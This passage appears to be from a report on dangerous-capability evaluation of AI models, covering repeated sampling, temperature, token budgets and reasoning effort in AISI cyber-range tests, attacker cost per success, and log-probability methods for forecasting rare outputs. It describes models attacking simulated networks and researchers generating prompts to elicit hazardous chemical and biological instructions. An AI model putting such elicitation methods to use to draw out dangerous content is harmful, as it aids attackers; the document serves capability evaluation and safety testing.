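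This supports their claim, though only for one small model and one short test. Their evidence from individual problems is weaker. In one example, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even if the success rate had been the same at both temperatures, the chance of no successes at 0.9 would have been about one in seven.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied the question in much more detail. They ran four models on code, mathematics and reasoning problems, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every problem, the model either always succeeded at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or always failed at zero, improved up to some best temperature, and then declined.

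They then calculated the best mix of temperatures for each number of attempts. At some numbers of attempts, the mix beat any one fixed temperature by about 10%, but most of that advantage disappeared when they compared it with a single temperature chosen to suit that number.

Their explanation uses the k × p rule. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures. Splitting the attempts between those temperatures gives each problem only half the attempts at its best temperature. A compromise temperature gives both problems all the attempts, at a lower success rate. Splitting therefore helps only if the compromise cuts the success rate by more than half. For most problems of similar difficulty, the temperatures that work well overlap enough to avoid that.

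Temperature also matters mainly for problems that the model could plausibly either solve or miss in the attempts it has. With 100 attempts, the model will solve a problem with a 50% success rate at almost any sensible temperature, and will almost certainly miss one with a rate of one in a million. Problems with success rates of roughly 0.2% to 3% account for most of the difference between temperatures. With more attempts, harder problems start to affect the comparison, and their best temperatures may differ from those of the easier ones.

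The largest model that Orly and colleagues tested has 20 billion parameters, so the 10% figure may not hold for leading models.

### Variation at temperature zero

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. For example, standard computer arithmetic gives very slightly different results for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order of the model's additions depends on which other requests the provider processes in the same batch. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

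In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that accuracy can move by a few points between runs with the same settings, and by more for reasoning models, because an early change can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

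A single run at temperature zero is therefore less repeatable than it appears. The variation between runs is also a poor substitute for sampling, because it occurs only where two tokens are nearly tied. Repeated attempts at zero produce far fewer distinct answers than the same number of attempts at a higher temperature.

### Reasoning models

Codex wrote its code straight away, while current reasoning models work through a problem first and can try several approaches within one attempt. They still benefit from repeated attempts. In the code-generation study, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview improved with more samples up to about 32 and then levelled off.

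Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, code and visual problems before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before training than after it. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26% to 42.5% but lowered the score for 256 attempts.

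Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without teaching them to solve new ones. The loss of variety explains only part of the decline at high k. When they raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original model's, it improved only slightly.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original version on competition mathematics at every number of attempts. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one group of tasks, the trained model was slightly behind at one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but four points ahead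 at 64 attempts.

Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities is still an open question. Either of two models can overtake the other as the number of attempts per task increases. If a developer reports that a new model scores no higher than its predecessor with one attempt per task, that is therefore weak evidence that the new model is no more dangerous.

### Best-of-n needs a checker

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody knows which one, whereas best-of-n counts only the output that the checker picks. The two scores are equal if the checker is perfect; otherwise, best-of-n is lower.

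Chen and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex-S on HumanEval. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the unit tests. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Picking by total log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because each extra token lowers the total, which favours short programs.

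The gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it can grow with the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems with no automatic checker. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried several ways of choosing a final answer, including taking the most common one and using a scoring model, but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. If the correct answer appears in only 1% of attempts, a majority vote will select a more common mistake instead.

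More attempts can even make the chosen answer worse. A scoring model mistakenly gives some wrong answers high scores, and drawing more outputs creates more chances for this mistake. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the chosen answer can get worse when the scores of wrong answers vary widely, because the highest score then tends to belong to a wrong answer.

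*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out a similar weakness in simple pass-or-fail checkers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 10 right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so about 17% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing 10,000 answers instead doesn't change that share.

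### Whether an unrecognised success matters

Critics of high-k testing can reasonably object that one success in 100 attempts is little help to a user who cannot tell it from the 99 failures. The strength of this objection depends on the task.

This objection to pass@k is weak for much of hacking, because an attempt to break into a system either gains access or doesn't, and the attacker finds out at once. Failed attempts may still harm the attacker's chances, for instance by alerting the defenders, but the attacker can often practise on a private copy of the software first. In that case, pass@k is a fair measure of what the attacker can achieve.

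The checker doesn't have to be very good, either. On a harder set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex, discarded those that failed any of the three examples given in the question, and submitted one of the rest. This raised the score on the introductory problems from 4.1% to 22.8%; a perfect checker would have reached 25.0%. On the competition-level problems, the score rose from 0.02% to 3.0%, and a perfect checker would have reached 3.2%.

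The objection is much stronger where checking is slow or needs expertise. A novice who receives 100 laboratory protocols may only be able to find the one that works by trying them, which could take months. For such tasks, how often the user would choose a correct answer is more informative than pass@k. An evaluator could measure this by asking novices to choose, or by selecting answers with the kind of checker novices would have.

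Recognition also matters less when many people use a model. If a million people each ask once and act on the reply, a success rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 successes, even though no user compared answers. The same applies when the model itself could cause the harm, for example by deleting files it was told to leave alone.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for measuring three things separately: whether any attempt is correct, how often the checker then finds a correct one, and how often the final answer is right. This seems the best approach for dangerous capabilities too, since a low final score could come from a weak model or from a weak checker, and someone may later build a better checker without changing the model.

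Evaluators also need to be careful with their checkers. If a grading program wrongly passes 0.5% of failed attempts, a model with no ability will appear to solve 39% of tasks within 100 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, although removing those problems made little difference to their findings. Wu and colleagues ran 13,312 attempts and got some new correct answers, but an automatic review of the reasoning classified them as lucky guesses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce more wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, so evaluators should measure a checker's error rate again for each new model. When a model is given many attempts, someone should read the successful transcripts before reporting a dangerous capability.

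### A cap on attempts or a temperature fixed at 1

A developer might limit the number of attempts, or might fix the temperature at 1, as some public interfaces now do. The evidence suggests that a tight cap on attempts usually hinders an evaluator more than a fixed temperature does.

Capping attempts at one would have cut Codex 12B's measured score from 72% to 29%, and capping them at ten would have cut it to 47%. Chen and colleagues do not report exactly how much using a temperature of 1 throughout would have lowered the score, but they chose that temperature for Codex-S at 100 attempts. In the experiments by Orly and colleagues, the best mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature tested by only about 10% at that fixed temperature's weaker points.

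An evaluator can also make up for a poor temperature with more attempts. If a temperature of 1 cuts the success rate on a hard task from 3% to 1%, three times as many attempts restore the original pass@k. It is much harder to make up for fewer attempts with a better temperature, which would have to raise the success rate on a hard task almost a hundredfold to offset a cut from 100 attempts to one.

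However, when any wrong token would make a long answer fail, a higher temperature can prevent most of the successes a model would otherwise have. Some tasks may be solvable only within a narrow range of temperatures. A fixed temperature also makes it harder to reproduce results that a developer obtained at a different one. These problems are probably smaller for recent reasoning models if their developers sample at a temperature of 1 during training, as Yue and colleagues did in their own training runs.

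The ranking depends on the temperature being 1. If a developer fixed it at zero, extra attempts would mostly repeat the same answer, so allowing many attempts would help little.

The number of attempts an evaluator should ask for depends on the lowest success rate that would be worrying. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator needs about 150 attempts per task if the success rate is 2%, and about 600 if it is 0.5%. That many attempts are cheap for short programs like those in HumanEval. But for a hacking task that uses a million tokens per attempt, at $10 per million tokens, 600 attempts would cost $6,000. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between more attempts and longer ones.

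## Token budgets and reasoning effort in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Longer attempts help only if a model can use the extra tokens. Until late 2025, most models could not do this on hacking tasks because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so a bigger budget mostly just raised the cost. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that newer models keep improving with much larger budgets. It has since tested the effect of token caps in software, mathematics and medicine as well.

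### Cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens

AISI worked with Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. No model can take in 50 million tokens at once, so both used a form of compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary.

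For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older and newer models both did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more and made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely, so in another run the models might have needed fewer tokens for some of the tasks they solved late.

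The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 4 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 17. Adding another 17 points would take 1 billion tokens.

At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Repetition makes testing expensive, since running each of 100 tasks ten times would cost about $10,000 at that average.

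### Two simulated networks

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave models much longer tasks in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The score is the number of steps a model completes.

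Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, apparently relative to the score at 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the company network with 10 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the same model averaged 16 steps with 100 million. A cap of 10 million tokens would therefore have lowered its measured average by about six steps.

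The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged only 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. A large budget was not enough by itself on the industrial network, where the newest models averaged just 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

Counting steps also overstates the models' progress. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the company network, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole exercise. AISI now estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for the whole exercise.

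Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens for each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the industrial network in 3 of 10. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that no model finished the company network on less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

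Neither network has active defenders, and a model pays no penalty for setting off an alert. The results therefore apply to weakly defended systems.

### Software, mathematics, academic questions and medicine

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside hacking. They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. They changed the usual procedure in three ways:

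- They raised the budget for each run to between 5 million and 30 million tokens.
- They used compaction whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.
- They let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run, and stopped it if it kept giving the same one.

Each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs, it received feedback after each answer on whether the answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

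The table compares scores at the largest budget that published tests typically allow with scores at the budget in this study. The gains are averages over the six models.

| Test | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
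| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on mathematics and academic questions varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by 8 points.

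AISI's July post gives a much larger gain for software, about 25%. That figure covers the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the table starts from the most generous published budgets, where the models had already made most of their progress. Limiting a model to 7 million tokens on TerminalBench therefore lowers its measured performance only a little, but limiting it to 1 million may lower it a great deal. Readers often cannot tell how large a budget was used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget.

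Letting the models answer repeatedly raised scores on all five tests, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. The smaller gain is more realistic for academic questions, because the person asking rarely has the answer. In hacking, the target system often provides this feedback.

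Even the 9-point figure is somewhat high, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Under this rule, a score can never fall as the budget grows.

The study also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs solved 61% of the questions at least once, while the long run solved 42%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget added only 3 points, and it helped only near the largest budgets tested. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. Evaluators should therefore make each attempt long enough for the task before adding more attempts.

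Eventually, though, starting new attempts becomes a better use of tokens than extending a single run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. If the best of 100 independent attempts competes with the best of 10, it will win ten times as often as it loses, because the best of all 110 is ten times as likely to be in the larger group. Making ten times as many attempts is therefore worth 400 points. At the largest budgets, every system gained less than that from using ten times as many tokens in a single run.

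### Unfinished runs that count as failures

To see which tasks a token cap affects most, AISI compared the number of tokens agents need with the time skilled people need. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it took the successful run with the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time.

If a model needs 10,000 tokens for every minute a task would take a person, a cap of 2.5 million tokens is ten times what it needs for a 25-minute task and just enough for one that takes a little over four hours. An eight-hour task would take 4.8 million tokens, so the model would fail it under this cap however capable it is. Raising the cap to 4.8 million could let the model finish the eight-hour task but would make no difference on the 25-minute one.

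With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so any failures on that task under the cap were due to the token limit rather than a lack of ability.

The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how many tokens a model needs. AISI estimates that each of those six tasks would take an expert more than eight hours, but GPT-5.5 finished five of them within 2.5 million tokens.

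Running out of tokens explains only some failures. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, when models were told whether their answers were right, 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench used up all 10 million tokens. On the other four tests, the share was 14% or less, and the remaining failed runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. An evaluator who records why each run stopped can report these two kinds of failure separately. A test needs a larger budget if many runs are unfinished, but probably needs another change, such as better tools or fresh attempts, if models mostly repeat wrong answers.

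### Two hours or fourteen

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes with a given probability. AISI uses a probability of 80%, and estimated a horizon of 16 minutes on its cyber tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

Raising the token cap twentyfold, to 50 million, increased one recent model's estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimate for the most capable models rose about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14, which means that each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a little more than half on average.

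The 14-hour estimate is unreliable. When AISI described the task set earlier in the year, the longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI also said then that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a time horizon.

Part of the gap between 2 hours and 14 hours could come from the way AISI compared budgets. AISI appears to have estimated the lower-budget scores by treating longer runs as if they had stopped early. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget in advance. A model that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might skip some checks and finish in time.

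A low token cap also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

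The likely reason is that older models get stuck before reaching the cap, while newer ones are more often still making progress when their tokens run out. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues levelled off early, while later ones generally went on improving. Most of the difference between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Using fewer tokens per task contributed less.

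*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports no consistent trend in how much models gain from each extra token, in contrast to findings that newer models gain more. It does report that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, which would be enough to explain why newer models lose more under a fixed cap. If two models improve at the same rate but one levels off at 5 million tokens and the other at 50 million, the second loses far more under a cap of 2.5 million.

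### Scores at different effort levels

McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at a high effort setting, so their experiments don't show how a lower setting would have affected scores. Independent testers have published scores by effort level for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The first column of scores below is an index combining several tests, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The other two columns come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out.

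| Effort | Artificial Analysis index | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the first two columns, raising effort from low to high made a large difference, and raising it from high to maximum made a much smaller one. An evaluator who tested at low effort would have seriously underestimated the model. In the standard setup, however, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort.

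Higher reasoning effort did not always make a test more expensive. The standard ARC-AGI-3 test cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves.

In the last column, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction in long games. In OpenAI's setup, the model scored nearly 97% even without reasoning, and high effort slightly outscored maximum. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about three times as high while producing a sixth of the output tokens. An evaluator who asks for maximum effort should therefore also check whether the interface keeps the model's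 reasoning between requests.

Results for Claude Opus 5 are just as mixed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, at both high and maximum effort. That left little room to improve, but on the harder ARC-AGI-2 its score also rose only slightly, from 88.3% to 90.4%. Effort mattered far more on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Elo ratings of 1223 at low effort, 1470 at medium and 1861 at maximum. With a gap of 638 points, work done at maximum effort should beat work done at low effort about 39 times for every loss.

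None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, and the effect depends on the task. The safest approach is to run the whole test at the highest setting. If that costs too much, an evaluator could run a sample of tasks at several levels and see where the score stops rising. Outside evaluators may not have time even for this. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because its testing window was short.

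### What an attacker would pay for one success

Tests with tens of millions of tokens may exaggerate the risk from ordinary criminals, who don't have an AI company's computers. Whether they do depends largely on how much a successful attempt costs.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by p. A $10 run that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success on average. The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, or $140, and a 95% chance within 59, or $590.

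Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies this measure to two of its own cyber challenges. On one, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On the other, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount, but a report that gave only the success rates would make both look like minor risks.

Prices also vary widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The DeepSeek model got less far, but its price shows that a run with a large token budget can be cheap.

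A larger token budget can increase the number of tokens used per success. To show how much a cap can matter, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run uses its full budget, the short runs take 40 million tokens per success and the long runs take 167 million, so an attacker who can try again would do better with short runs.

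This reasoning fails if the 5% is an average over tasks the model solves easily and tasks that no 2-million-token run can finish, because repeating short runs would never solve the harder tasks. An evaluator can rule this out only by running some long attempts.

On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeed and very long ones waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success. This is a good estimate of what an attacker trying to save money would choose, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all may need a much larger budget.

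The critic's objection is stronger when failure has consequences. Irregular accepts that cost per success is a poor guide to attacks on a single well-defended target, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the route. An attacker who gets only one or two attempts cannot use a 5% success rate, however cheap the runs are. Less skilled attackers may also be unable to reproduce the evaluator's setup, which raises their costs. The measure is most suitable when attackers target many poorly defended systems and need only a few successes.

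When a model never succeeds, the evaluator should report how much it spent trying. As Irregular notes, a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Even after 100 failures at $10 each, a success rate of 3% remains possible, which would put the cost per success at about $333.

### Fixed budgets for comparing models

AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some purposes, even though it says the cap understates what models can do. It says it keeps the cap to make results comparable over time and to prevent the best models from solving nearly everything, which would leave no way to tell them apart.

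Both are good reasons. If an evaluator tested last year's model with 2.5 million tokens and this year's with 50 million, it couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. A low cap can also be enough to rank models. AISI matched open-weight models with the closed models closest to them in ability, and got the same matches at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The estimated speed of progress did change with the budget, so a capped test is more reliable for ranking models than for estimating a trend.

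Evaluators also have to decide what to hold constant. Matching effort labels is not enough. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored the same on its index as Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, but cost about $1,200 to run instead of $4,800. Equal token budgets are fairer, but token prices differ between models. Equal spending is most relevant for judging what an attacker could do, but less suitable for comparisons over several years because prices keep falling. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two by reporting both tokens and dollars.

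METR considers a single fixed budget adequate when scores level off early, but less useful when they are still rising at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. An evaluator can do this without repeating every test at each budget. If each run gets 50 million tokens and the evaluator records how many it had used when it succeeded, the same runs provide a score for every smaller budget. METR warns, however, that a model might have worked differently had it known the limit.

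AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer enable a model to complete new tasks. It is also looking for ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Until such forecasts are reliable, an outside evaluator needs permission to run at least some attempts far beyond the usual cap.

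## Log-probabilities as a way to measure rare answers

Repeated attempts will reveal a rare answer only if the evaluator can run enough of them, and some answers matter even at rates far too low for a normal test to detect. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a one-in-a-million behaviour could appear thousands of times a day at that scale. Log-probabilities sometimes let an evaluator work out how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

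### Scoring a single answer

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular five-token answer. Given the text before each token, the five tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. The product is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The corresponding log-probabilities sum to −1.61 − 2.30 − 3.00 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −9.21.

Scoring gives the evaluator all five values in a single pass through the model. Without scoring, the evaluator has to sample. The answer appears on average once in 10,000 draws, and a sample of that size has only a 63% chance of including it.

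If the answer never appears in n independent draws, the evaluator can use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below 3/n. The rule works because an answer with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing, which is roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small and falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. Showing that the rate is below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 draws without the answer appearing. Measuring a rate of 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 instances of the answer, or about a million draws.

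Sampling needs only black-box access, but scoring a chosen answer by its log-probability requires grey-box access. Log-probabilities for the model's own output are not a substitute, because the model may never produce the answer being measured.

A list of the 20 most likely tokens can replace scoring if the evaluator is also allowed to write the start of the model's reply (prefilling). The evaluator looks up the first token's probability, adds that token to the reply, and repeats this for each remaining token, making five requests in total. At most 20 tokens can have a probability of 0.05 or more, so the list would include every token in this answer. If a rarer token were missing from the list, the evaluator would learn only an upper limit on its probability.

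### Less noise in a test score

Token probabilities can also make an ordinary test score more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of an average score on n questions into two parts:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, so Var(x) reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second term is the average variance from sampling, since a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For a question with success probability p, σ² is p(1 − p).

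Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, and the model gives A a probability of 10%, B 60%, C 25% and D 5%. An evaluator who samples one answer will record a 0 three times out of four and a 1 otherwise, while one who reads the probability of C will record 0.25 every time. Reading the probability for every question removes E[σ²], the average variance from sampling answers, from the formula. A short list of alternatives is enough, since the evaluator needs the probability of only one letter.

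Miller calculates the gain for a test on which the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so sampling causes two-thirds of the variance. Averaging K answers per question divides the sampling part by K. The table shows this for a test with 200 questions.

| Method | Standard error of the score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 sampled answer per question | 3.5 |
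| 2 sampled answers | 2.9 |
| 4 sampled answers | 2.5 |
| 10 sampled answers | 2.2 |
| Probability of the right answer | 2.0 |

Taking ten samples per question works almost as well as reading the probabilities, and it takes little compute when each answer is one letter. But the remaining 2.0 points of uncertainty come from treating the 200 questions as a random selection from a larger pool. If the evaluator cares only about those questions, perhaps because they cover every step of a dangerous procedure, reading the probabilities gives an exact score.

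The gain is also larger when success is rare. If a model has a 1% chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly, one round of sampling has a 13% chance of producing no right answers, whereas the probabilities would show the 1% immediately.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system being measured. For example, a model's chances of correctly answering the questions on a true-or-false test might be spread evenly between one-third and 1, for an average score of 67%. At temperature zero, it would correctly answer every question on which its chance was above one-half and miss the rest, so its score would rise to 75%.

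Charnock and colleagues cite Miller in arguing that evaluators should be given log-probabilities. But Miller recommends reading probabilities only when the model answers without reasoning first, which excludes most tests of current reasoning models. When the model does reason first, Miller suggests repeated sampling instead.

### Forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000

Scoring an answer by its log-probability saves the most sampling when an evaluator has many prompts and the answer is unlikely on all of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict whether a model that passes a small test would fail in wider use.

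In one study, researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they chose one sentence containing key information and scored how likely each prompt was to produce it. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability.

The forecast predicts how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues first converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that the score exceeded by one prompt in n should follow a straight line when n is large:

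log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 it is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

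Forecasts made from 900 prompts of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across tests of various sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

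This experiment would have been impractical with sampling alone. Putting an upper limit of 0.0001 on the probability of a rare answer for each of 1.9 million prompts would take 57 billion samples. At 50 tokens per reply and $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $28 million.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive later. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break that assumption.

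### Many wordings of one answer

A model can give the same instructions in many different words, so the probability of any one wording understates how often the model gives those instructions. Suppose a model writes a correct 100-token explanation and each token has a probability of 80%. That exact explanation has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion (0.8¹⁰⁰), even if the model explains the point correctly every time it is asked.

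The probability of one wording is a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, because the model can express the same behaviour in other words. A high value is a clear warning, but the behaviour may still be likely when the value is low.

To test whether their forecasts held for other wordings, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword. The highest probabilities still roughly followed a straight line for many substances. But this test required generating at least a million full replies, whereas scoring log-probabilities would have taken 10,000 passes through the model.

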